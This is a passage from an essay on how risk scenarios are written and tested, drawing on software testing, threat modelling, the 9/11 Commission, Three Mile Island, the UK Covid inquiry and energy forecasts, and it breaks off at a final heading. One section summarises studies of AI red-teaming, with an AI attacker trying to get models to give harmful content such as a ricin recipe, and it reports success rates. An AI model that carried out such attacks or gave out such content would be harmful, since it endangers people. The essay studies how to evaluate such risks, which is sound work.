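These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of being handed somebody else's scenarios. The scripted testers wrote their own cases, so they had already thought through the features before testing. Any fixation they had was on their own ideas, whereas the engineering students in the design experiments copied a sample that another person had drawn. The researchers also knew most of the defects in advance, and a tester could usually recognise one on sight, such as a text editor losing a file. Some harms from AI may be harder to identify, since people may argue for years about whether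 a model has harmed public debate.

### Finding threats with a list

Security specialists do something closer to writing risk scenarios when they identify how someone might attack a system that has not been built yet. In STRIDE, a popular technique from Microsoft, analysts go through a diagram of the system and consider six kinds of threat at each part, such as impersonation, information leaks, and attacks that block the service.

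*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) compared the threats that 57 master's students found using the technique with the researchers' own analysis. The students found just under two valid threats an hour. About four in five of the threats they listed were valid, but they found only about a third of all the valid threats.

Someone checking the entries in one of these lists would have found little wrong with them, but wouldn't have discovered the two thirds of threats that were missing. The study had no group working without STRIDE, so we can't tell whether the technique caused the omissions. Unaided students might have missed even more. But the study does show that beginners following a systematic procedure can produce a list that is far from complete, even when the procedure's categories are meant to cover everything.

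Unlike STRIDE's six broad categories, catalogues list specific threats, often with countermeasures. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues tested them with air traffic management professionals in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (2015). People without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and countermeasures as good as those of security experts who had none. Some of the same researchers gave 18 master's students either a general catalogue or one specific to the field. Both groups did equally well, although students with the specific catalogue found theirs more useful.

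So a list can substitute for some expertise, which matters to AI companies that have few specialists in, say, radiological weapons. But the study compared the quality of the answers, and a person can describe three threats well and still miss a fourth. The study also didn't give the experts a list, so we don't know whether one would have reminded them of something or kept them from thinking beyond it. That question is more relevant to a company that already employs experts.

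### Instructions for attacking AI models

Designers of AI red-teaming exercises also choose how much to guide testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a general request to make the model behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories.

They then ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three types of harm, at three levels of detail, giving 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked how to make the poison ricin. From each set, an AI attacker wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five AI models, and another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of attacks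 that succeeded.

| Type of harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people's control over their own lives | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall differences are small, though larger for some models. Against GLM-5.2, the most capable of the five, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrower ones about 5%. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, once as the attacker and once as the target.

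The higher success rate for broad instructions doesn't show that they find more faults, because the attacks did not all have the same goal. An attacker with a broad instruction can choose something that is easy to get from the model, an option not open to one who has to obtain a recipe for ricin. The success rate also counts mild and severe harms equally, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. A company that is worried about poisons will learn more from a 5% success rate on poisons than from a 14% success rate on whatever the attacker chose.

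Success rates also don't measure variety. Suppose 20 of one team's 100 attacks succeed, all by presenting the request as fiction, while 10 of another team's 100 succeed, in eight different ways. The first team has the higher success rate, but the second has told the company much more about its model. This is a particular problem for the finding that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%). Design fixation would lead people to copy the examples, and copying one that works raises the success rate. The researchers also didn't assign the examples separately from the original instructions, of which there were only five, so something else about those instructions may explain the difference.

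The nearest evidence about variety comes from human red-teamers. In 2024 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave them instructions assembled from components, such as which safety rule to attack and which group of people the attack should concern. The findings covered the range of risks better than those of earlier, more open-ended exercises, at no extra cost. This makes sense, because people left to themselves tend to choose the same few topics, and an instruction can send someone to a topic that nobody would have picked. But the researchers compared their results with other teams' exercises rather than randomly assigning people to guided or free attacks. The instructions could also spread people only across categories that the researchers had already thought of.

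As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned human red-teamers to guided or free search and counted the different kinds of failure they found. Until one does, the software results are the best guide, and they support using both kinds of search. Specific tasks probably help with risks whose mechanisms people already understand, especially if the testers are new to those risks. Time spent on exploration is no less productive, and only exploration can find a kind of failure that no instruction mentions.

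Feffer and colleagues also recommend that companies disclose the instructions they gave testers, or at least describe how specific the instructions were and whether they included examples. The EU Code requires companies to report evaluation results, but a result such as "testers found few ways to manipulate users" could mean that the model is safe or that the testers were told to look in the wrong places.

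## What did the 9/11 Commission mean by a failure of imagination?

After a disaster, investigators can compare what happened with what government officials had thought of beforehand. The best-known example is the investigation of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when 19 members of the terrorist network al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The 9/11 Commission, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats, published its report in July 2004.

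In the executive summary, the Commission called the failure of imagination the government's most important failure. Many people took this to mean that nobody had thought of using an airliner as a weapon, and some officials had said so. In 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said she didn't think anybody could have predicted such an attack. Some of the officials and airline executives who testified in January 2004 said they had never considered one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*.

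In chapter 11 of its report, "Foresight—and Hindsight", the 9/11 Commission listed four kinds of failure, in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", and mainly criticized what officials did with the idea once they had it.

### Who had thought of it

The idea of using a plane as a weapon was decades old. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to seize a plane at Baltimore's airport and crash it into the White House. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner. They probably meant to set off explosives above Paris, though they may have planned to fly into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a captured plotter told the Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report of a Libyan plot to fly a plane into the World Trade Center.

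Nobody could corroborate the Libyan report. According to the 9/11 Commission's endnotes, an aviation security official also found the plan improbable because Libyan planes lacked the range. The official had evidently assumed that the Libyans would fly their own aircraft across the Atlantic. Range would not have been a problem if they had hijacked a plane in Boston.

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, took the idea further than most. He told the Commission that he owed his concern more to Tom Clancy's novels than to the intelligence agencies. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. When he asked officials from several agencies what they could do, those from the Pentagon said they could send up fighters but would need to ask the president for rules on using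 force, and had no mechanism for doing so. The exercise was detailed enough to expose this gap, but it ended without a clear solution.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, had also considered the idea. In August 1999 its intelligence analysts wrote a paper on the danger of a hijacking by Osama bin Laden's network, and a "suicide hijacking operation" was one of the paper's few main scenarios. The analysts judged it "an option of last resort", because the hijackers would die and so could not negotiate a prisoner exchange. Reports from late 1998 had suggested that bin Laden wanted to trade hostages for prisoners, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric in an American jail.

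Planners at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards North American airspace, ran exercises against aircraft used as weapons. The planes in these exercises came from overseas, so the defenders had time to identify them and send up fighters. For one exercise in 2001, someone suggested that a hijacked airliner from abroad crash into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the idea as too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

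In 1996 President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation security. It looked hard for dangers and consulted experts inside and outside government, but it was the one body that apparently missed the idea of suicide hijackings, which its report did not mention. The report concentrated on bombs, which had killed far more people on aircraft than hijackings had. This kind of omission would be expected from the car experiments, but it was not typical, since other officials knew of the scenario and did little with it.

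### How large an attack could be

The Commission also used "imagination" in a second sense. It thought leaders knew al-Qaeda was dangerous but did not grasp how many people it might kill, or how soon. Before 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The intelligence agencies completed their last full estimate of the terrorist threat in 1995. Their six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences, and they did not produce another before the attacks.

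Clarke was among the most alarmed people in the government. A week before the attacks, he sent Rice a note asking her to imagine the day after an al-Qaeda strike, but even he wrote of "hundreds" of dead Americans, not thousands. The flood-plain managers who treated the last flood as the worst possible made a similar mistake. Past losses seem to have limited people's idea of future ones, and a more detailed hijacking scenario would not have corrected that unless someone had also estimated the number of deaths.

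A Justice Department lawyer did work out something close to it. He wrote 34 pages in March 2000, apparently on his own initiative, on the legal problems of shooting down a civilian plane. He argued that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy almost any building in the world. The Commission called the analysis prescient, but it was a legal analysis.

### The four steps

According to the Commission, the task was to "flesh out and test" the scenarios and then find a way to turn them into action. The government already had methods for this. Analysts had spent decades after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 working out how to avoid another surprise, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The Commission found four steps that almost all of these methods share:

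1. Think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Name telltale indicators, meaning signs that someone is preparing one of the most dangerous attacks.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where possible.
4. Build defences that stop the most dangerous attacks, or at least give earlier warning.

The Commission then applied these steps to aircraft, as the CIA's Counterterrorist Center could have done before 2001. An analyst who thinks through the attack from the terrorists' point of view soon sees that their main difficulty is finding someone who can fly a large jet and is willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a person before. One possible indicator is a suspected extremist who takes lessons on large jets or tries to buy an advanced flight simulator. The agencies could have asked their officers to report such cases.

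In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported that possible terrorists might be interested in flight training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. CIA director George Tenet received a briefing on him under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the government's warnings, because nobody had worked out beforehand what such news might mean.

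For the fourth step, the Commission listed changes that officials could have found by checking a suicide hijacking against each layer of airline security. They could have put more names on the no-fly list, searched the passengers whom the computer flagged, placed armed marshals on domestic flights, strengthened cockpit doors, and prepared crews and air traffic controllers for a different kind of hijacking. Searches alone would not necessarily have stopped the hijackers, because the Commission's staff thought that a number of them carried short knives, which the rules allowed on board.

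The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It made an important exception for analysts of al-Qaeda's attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, who did seem to apply the methods regularly.

The Commission did not claim that this work drew attention away from aircraft, but people seem to have associated very large attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999 took warnings of catastrophic terrorism to be about such weapons, and played down even those warnings. NORAD's planners imagined that an incoming plane might carry a weapon of mass destruction. An attack that killed thousands with short knives and jet fuel did not fit this assumption. The EU Code also puts these weapons first on its list of fixed risks, and its signatories could make the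 same association.

### Too little detail

In the summer of 2001 the US government received more threat reports than ever before, but few gave a time, place, method or target. Reports on threats abroad were more specific, and officials acted on them. For example, they quickly closed the American embassy in Yemen when they learned of a threat to it. According to chapter 8 of the 9/11 Commission's report, when officials could not tell where an attack would happen, they presumed it would be overseas. Domestic agencies had no plan for responding to the threat, and nobody told them to make one.

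The FAA gave airlines and airports a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings, but with the reassurance that "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". Between May and the attacks, the FAA held 27 security briefings for airlines. Two covered hijackings overseas, and none covered suicide hijackings. According to a later staff report, summarised in JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005), the FAA received at least 52 warnings about al-Qaeda between April and 11 September. None was specific enough to trigger particular precautions.

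The FAA waited for specific warnings before it acted, so its analysts never had to develop their one-line scenario into steps. A specific warning contains evidence, such as the name of an airport that plotters have chosen, which the FAA could not have produced by reasoning alone. But anyone at the FAA could have used what they knew in 1999 to write a specific scenario, because that only required working out how an attack could succeed.

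Concrete information also moves people to act, as the Commission found in the events of late 1999. Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings. Soon afterwards a US customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. The story led the television news, the public swamped FBI offices with calls, and agencies shared information that they normally kept to themselves. "Terrorism had a face", the Commission wrote. Ressam's arrest was not the only reason for this response, because people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium. A written scenario would probably have had less effect than a real arrest. The public was also watching for people like Ressam, which might not have helped them notice a student pilot.

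### The wrong details

Many of the defences in place on 11 September relied on a fairly precise picture of an attack. The 9/11 Commission's staff described these defences in two statements they read out at hearings in 2004, *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* and *Improvising a Homeland Defense*.

| What officials assumed | What they built on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bomber will not fly with his own bomb | When the computer flagged a passenger, airlines took extra care only with checked bags | It flagged nine or ten of the 19 hijackers, and all of them boarded |
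| Hijackers want to land and negotiate | Crews learned not to fight hijackers and to discourage passengers from trying | On the first plane, a hijacker said they were returning to the airport |
| A hijacked plane stays easy to identify | Controllers expected the pilot to report the hijacking by radio or by a special code | Hijackers switched off the identifying signal on three of the four planes |
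| There is time to ask for permission | A request for fighters went up to the Defense Department and back down | The military had nine minutes' notice of one hijacking and less of the others |

The Commission's staff judged the hijacking procedure "unsuited in every respect" to that day. Earlier hijackers had wanted to negotiate, and crews who stayed calm had probably saved lives. But the 9/11 hijackers seem to have known that crews were trained to stay calm and used this to their advantage. Passengers who believed that the plane was returning to the airport had good reason to sit still.

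Both sides of the argument about detail can cite this case. Clarke's exercise shows that a detailed scenario can find a gap that a vague one would not, and the Commission's list of security changes shows how much more officials could have found in the same way. The FAA's paper shows the danger of detail. Its analysts had a fairly detailed story about hostages and prisoners, and they set suicide hijacking aside because it did not serve the purpose of that story. A longer list of scenarios would not have helped them, because suicide hijacking was already on it. They needed a second story, about hijackers who wanted to kill as many people as possible. Such a story was plausible, since suicide attackers had already used truck bombs.

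Many officials were also falsely reassured because no one had bombed or hijacked a flight within the United States for over a decade. They took this as proof that the system worked, although government auditors had repeatedly found that it did not and had published their findings.

### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

The Commission acknowledged that the failure of imagination was easy to see afterwards. It quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, she wrote, it is full of conflicting meanings.

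Pearl Harbor is a close parallel in some ways. In late 1941 the American government knew that a Japanese attack was coming but thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target, much as officials in 2001 expected an attack overseas. Some officials had also imagined an attack like the one that came. In March 1941 two American commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack there was an air raid, probably launched from aircraft carriers. The army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, prepared for sabotage instead. He had his planes parked close together so that soldiers could guard them more easily, which also made them easy for Japanese pilots to hit.

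*Donald Rumsfeld Revealed* (Danner, 2014) describes a documentary scene in which Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary in 2001, says of Pearl Harbor that people were "chasing the wrong rabbit". The director, Errol Morris, asks him whether it was a failure of imagination or a failure to look at the available intelligence. In Hawaii, as at the FAA, it seems to have been neither, because people had imagined the attack and had some intelligence but prepared for something else.

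Clarke made the hindsight objection more forcefully in his testimony. He thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA, testified that everyone had to direct limited resources to the threats that history and current intelligence pointed to.

Her defence is reasonable for the budget, but less so for the analysis. The FAA's security office had considered suicide hijackings since at least March 1998, and thinking one through would have taken few resources. Clarke's point about numbers is weaker than it sounds, because thousands of warnings may concern only a handful of methods, and the FAA's analysts had reduced the hijacking threat to a few scenarios.

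A scenario can also help people deal with too much information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 foreigners train at American flight schools in a year and four of them are plotters. If the FBI looks for "foreigners learning to fly", it has 10,000 people to check. An analyst who has worked through the attack would look for something narrower, such as a beginner who pays in cash for lessons on large jets. If this description fits three of the plotters and one in 200 of the others, the FBI has about 53 people to check, including the three plotters. The detail makes the search possible, but the search misses anyone who doesn't match the description, including the fourth plotter, who trained in the normal way.

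These replies don't fully answer the hindsight objection. The Commission knew which scenario to apply the four steps to. Officials in 1999 would have had to apply them to truck bombs, poisoned water and attacks on ports as well, and nobody knows how many of these exercises would have been worth the effort. Better analysis also might not have saved anyone. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it immediately.

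### Organisation instead of imagination

Other critics think the Commission emphasized the wrong things. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the structure, culture and incentives of the CIA and FBI, which had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. She counted 340 recommendations for reforming intelligence in reports from the decade before the attacks, and found that the government had fully carried out only 35. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long argued in "The Perils of Shallow Theory" that the Commission did not explain the failure well enough to justify its reforms.

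Plenty of the Commission's own evidence supports these critics. In December 1998 Tenet wrote a memo saying "We are at war" with al-Qaeda and telling the intelligence agencies to spare no resources. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo was for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was for everyone else. The Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic analysis only in July 2001, then struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

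Two of the Commission's cases show that organisation and imagination were separate problems. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member and later one of the hijackers, had an American visa. It did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI, though sharing that information did not require anyone to imagine a scenario. News about Moussaoui did reach the CIA's director within days, but nothing came of it. Better communication would probably not have helped unless senior officials had some idea why an extremist might want to fly a jet.

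The Commission's biggest recommendations were also organisational. It wanted a single director over all the intelligence agencies and a national centre to combine their work on terrorism, and Congress created both in 2004. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner attacked these reforms in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). According to the Hoover Institution, which co-published the book, he found the Commission's analysis superficial, thought it had exaggerated the benefits of central control, and accused it of neglecting the scholarship on surprise attacks. The law professor Kenneth Anderson, in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), took the book's main message to be that governments have probably already reached the limits of what they can prevent.

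Posner's objection applies more to the reforms than to the four steps. A government can work through a scenario without a new director of intelligence, and even someone who thinks that most surprise attacks will succeed can support stronger cockpit doors. Central control might make failures of imagination more likely if one office decides which scenarios are realistic. The Commission's facts have been less controversial than its explanations. Philip Zelikow, who led its staff, told the University of Virginia 17 years later that its fact-finding had held up "astonishingly well". He is not a neutral judge, but critics such as Zegart relied on the same record.

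### Movie plots

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has warned since 2005 against defending only against "movie-plot threats", which are vivid, specific attack scenarios such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. He argues that if a country guards its stadiums against one plot, the attackers will go to a shopping centre instead. He would spend the money on measures such as investigation, intelligence and emergency services, which help whatever the plot is.

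Schneier's argument is strongest where attackers can easily switch targets and each defence protects only one of them. It applies less to the Commission's proposals, because several of them would work against many kinds of hijacker. Schneier himself has credited two changes with making flights safer after 2001: stronger cockpit doors, and passengers who know that they have to fight back. An analyst could have found both by working through the suicide hijacking plot in detail, and both defend against any group that wants to take over a cockpit, whatever its reasons.

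But even reinforced cockpit doors protect against some scenarios better than others. In 2015 the captain of a Germanwings airliner left the cockpit, and his co-pilot locked the reinforced door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. People had already imagined a pilot crashing on purpose, too. American newspapers and broadcasters discussed EgyptAir Flight 990 at length in 1999, after one of its pilots had most likely flown it into the sea deliberately.

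## What happened when planners prepared for a few detailed cases?

In three well-documented cases, engineers and health officials planned for a handful of scenarios that left out what then happened. A few well-chosen scenarios should have served them better than they served airline security, because water pipes and viruses can't exploit planners' expectations as the 9/11 hijackers did.

### A small leak at Three Mile Island

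In the 1970s, American regulators licensed a nuclear reactor only if its safety equipment could handle a list of "design basis accidents". The most prominent was a sudden break in a large pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. It seemed reasonable that a plant that could survive this could also survive smaller leaks.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction", as John Kemeny put it in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). Kemeny chaired the President's Commission on the accident (the Kemeny Commission). A valve opened to relieve pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators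 thought it meant the valve had closed.

The emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators had learned to worry about filling the system completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water no longer covered the reactor's core, which overheated and was severely damaged. The commission found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

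The commission blamed a "preoccupation" with large breaks. A large break drains a reactor so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond, so engineers who studied it learned a lot about equipment and very little about operators. A small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to act and may misread what is happening. Large breaks were also a poor guide to the danger from hydrogen, which can explode. During licensing, the plant's owner and the regulators had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to reach a significant level after a large break. At Three Mile Island, it burned or exploded within ten hours.

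An AI company could make the same mistake by testing its safeguards against the most skilled attackers it can imagine and assuming that safeguards that pass will handle everything else. They might still fail when an employee misreads a monitoring dashboard, because that is a different kind of problem.

People in the nuclear industry had foreseen this accident, much as officials before 2001 had thought of suicide hijackings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote that the fuel could have been damaged at full power. An official at the regulator and an engineer at another utility also raised the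 problem more than a year before the accident. Nobody passed any of this on to the companies that ran such reactors.

The work on large breaks was still useful. Engineers had designed the containment building to withstand the pressure from a broken pipe, and it held. Almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

### Searching thousands of accidents

Engineers already had a method, probabilistic risk assessment, that did not depend on choosing the right few accidents. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a pump that stops, and ask at each later step whether a safety function works or fails. The answers form a tree, and each route through it is one accident sequence. Four steps with two outcomes each give up to 16 sequences for a single initiating event, and a full study covers many initiating events. Analysts use fault trees to estimate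 the probability that each system fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its normal water supply three times a year. The relief valve sticks open in one of 50 such cases, the operators fail to notice in one of 10 of those cases, and they then turn down the emergency pumps in one of 5. Core damage would occur this way 3 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0012 times a year, or about once in 830 years. Now suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. Core damage would occur this way once in a million years. The less dramatic accident is 1,200 times as frequent because it starts with a much more common event.

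The American government had paid for a study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, which came out in draft in 1974. The Kemeny Commission noted that, by the study's figures, small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks reactors were designed to withstand, and could have the same consequences. By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the commission thought an accident like it "should have been expected" in that time. The regulators had not used the study systematically.

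"Expected" may be a little strong, because if such an accident happens once in 400 reactor-years on average, there is still a 37% chance of having none in 400. In 1978, a review panel found that the study's estimates were much more uncertain than reported, although it supported the method. After the accident, regulators relied on the method more, and in 1988 they told the operators of every plant to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident.

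Analysts using this method list the parts that can fail and work through the combinations, so they can find accident sequences that nobody has imagined, without having to guess which accident matters. They can still miss a part, or a connection like the shared cable route that let one fire disable five cooling systems at Browns Ferry. The method also required a lot of engineering data, which assessors don't have for most AI risks.

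### The UK's two epidemics

The UK's official Covid-19 inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*).

The government's risk assessments described each type of emergency through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible case. Infectious diseases had only two, and they differed enormously. The table gives the 2019 versions.

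| | Pandemic influenza | Another new disease | Covid-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 200,000 |
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | Tens of millions infected |
| Response | None assumed, because planners could not predict what would work | Contact tracing controls the outbreak | Lockdowns, mass testing and tracing, then vaccines |

Covid-19 killed about a thousand times as many people as the second scenario allowed for. The death toll was well within the influenza scenario, but planning for influenza concentrated on coping with illness and death, not on preventing infection. The second scenario did include contact tracing, but only for 2,000 patients. Covid-19 needed contact tracing for millions, and neither scenario gave anyone a reason to plan for that.

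The second scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The expert committee that advised on it in 2013 thought a similar outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department still based the scenario on SARS alone, in effect treating the size of one past outbreak as an upper limit.

The risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received only two interim plans by health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Readers of the assessments would have assumed that someone had planned for coronaviruses.

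Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that the unit did not have the capacity for several scenarios per pandemic risk, and that nobody could plan for everything. This is a serious objection to writing ten scenarios for every risk on a national list, but a much weaker one to adding a single scenario for a coronavirus that spreads as easily as influenza, because two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged since 2002. Several government departments and witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because of those two earlier coronaviruses.

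A single scenario can also distort decisions once an emergency has started. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, the most senior civil servant at the time, told the Covid inquiry that the government acted slowly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was. Ministers could discuss the odds of one scenario for weeks without asking what they would do if something close to it happened.

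### What the UK has changed

Hallett recommended that the four governments of the UK move away from single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios that represents both the different risks and the range within each one. She also recommended that they consider prevention, how emergencies can make each other worse, and what the country is able to do. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. It added that likelihood should not be the main factor in setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate.

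Before the report, the 2022 national assessment had already included more generic scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, which Hallett welcomed as a work in progress. In its response, the UK government pointed to a new Cabinet committee and a review of national resilience it had announced in July 2024. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since 2016.

As of late 2026, outsiders can't tell whether officials now write a representative range of scenarios for each risk, because the full assessment is classified and the public sees only a summary. The EU's AI Office has a similar problem if companies send it the results of their risk modelling without the scenarios.

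### Eighteen scenarios from one model

Both inquiries examined a disaster, but researchers can check old energy scenarios against the following decades whether or not anything went badly wrong. Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, in *Energy scenario choices* (2016), reviewed twelve sets of UK scenarios published between 1978 and 2002. For seven of the sets, they could compare actual total energy demand with the scenarios' figures.

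The first set of scenarios, in a 1978 government paper, contained a single forecast, yet the paper claimed to cover "a wide range of possible futures". Later sets had as many as 18 scenarios, but the range of futures they covered did not widen in proportion. In 1994, modellers produced 18 by combining three discount rates (roughly, the return that investors require) with six sets of assumptions about factors such as fuel prices and environmental concern. Each scenario was a run of the same computer model with different inputs.

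In 1995 a government department combined three rates of economic growth, between 1.75% and 2.75%, with two oil prices, $10 and $20 a barrel. It expected the six combinations to cover the likely outcomes, but actual demand fell outside their range.

All the scenarios assumed steady growth, and none included a recession. None of those from the 1980s and 1990s considered the privatisation of gas and electricity, which changed how companies chose power stations. The scenarios barely mentioned the decline of heavy industry. Modellers could easily change a growth rate, but the model had no input for privatisation, so running it eighteen times added little breadth.

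The scenarios from the 1970s and 1980s also overestimated the use of coal and underestimated the use of gas. In the 1990s, power companies built so many gas-fired stations that people called it the "dash for gas". Engineers had long known how to make electricity from gas, but energy planners agreed that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations. Trutnevyte and colleagues use the term "unexpected knowns" for developments like this, which people could have considered but had already agreed wouldn't happen.

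One scenario did anticipate the role of gas. In 1982, modellers at the University of Birmingham removed nuclear power from their model and found that gas filled part of the gap. The UK never gave up nuclear power, so the scenario was wrong, but it exposed a mistake that more plausible scenarios had hidden. AI risk assessors could do the same with little effort by removing an assumption they all share, such as that a human reviews an AI agent's work, and seeing which pathways appear.

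### Who wrote the scenarios

The widest range came from combining scenarios by different organisations. The campaign group Friends of the Earth published scenarios in which energy use fell radically. Many considered them extreme, but they came closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 projection.

Discussion between organisations had mixed effects. The Birmingham team used assumptions from both the government and its critics, and produced the widest range of any single set. The government took its critics into account when it updated its forecast in 1979, but ended up with a much narrower range. This seems to be because the Birmingham team kept the disagreement as separate scenarios, while the government looked for a compromise. A company that invites outside experts to comment on its scenarios could easily end up compromising in the same way.

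The habits seem to have lasted. In 2026 the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research organisation, published a workshop report which found that past UK energy scenarios had overestimated carbon capture and underestimated renewable energy. The centre's *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures* also describes how the bodies that commission scenarios decide what is in scope before modelling begins.

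Forecasters in the United States did no better. Between 1960 and 1980, many of them estimated how much energy the country would use in 2000. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting* (2013) reports that even those who gave fairly wide ranges missed the actual figure. On average, long-term forecasts of American energy demand were nearly 75% too high, according to Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*.

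### Is detail to blame?

The engineer Granger Morgan thinks that detailed storylines make such ranges too narrow. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* (2015), he repeated an argument, published with a colleague in 2008, that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes it harder for people to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. He was also troubled by a forecasting handbook that recommended using scenarios to get clients to accept a forecast.

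The first half of his argument fits the experiments on judged likelihood, but the British history doesn't fit the second half well. The model that produced the widest range in 1982 was also very detailed. The single forecast of 1978 was narrow but barely a story, since it mainly extended existing trends. The writers' shared assumptions about the future explain the narrow ranges at least as well as the amount of detail does. But the twelve sets also differed in who wrote them, why and when, so nobody can isolate the effect of detail.

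Morgan proposes instead starting from a quantity rather than a story. A team lists every development that could make the quantity very high and every one that could make it very low, then has critics revise both lists repeatedly. His student Vanessa Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. In her high case, electric cars raised demand about 40% above the historical trend, and in her low case, efficiency removed a further 40%. Her range was much wider than the one in the official projections, though those ran only to 2030. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but an extremely wide one would be useless, and nobody can check hers until 2050.

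Old scenarios are hard to test fairly because their writers usually present them as possibilities, and a possibility isn't wrong just because events took another course. Trutnevyte and colleagues instead asked whether the whole set of scenarios covered what happened and varied the factors that turned out to matter.

How accurate a scenario looks also depends on when it is checked. In the mid-2000s, some researchers warned that carbon dioxide emissions were rising at least as fast as in the worst scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Leggett and Logan (2008), in *Are Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rising More Rapidly Than Expected?*, replied that short-term comparisons "miss the mark" because the scenarios describe trends over many decades. Emissions grew much more slowly in the 2010s.

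### The plans that worked

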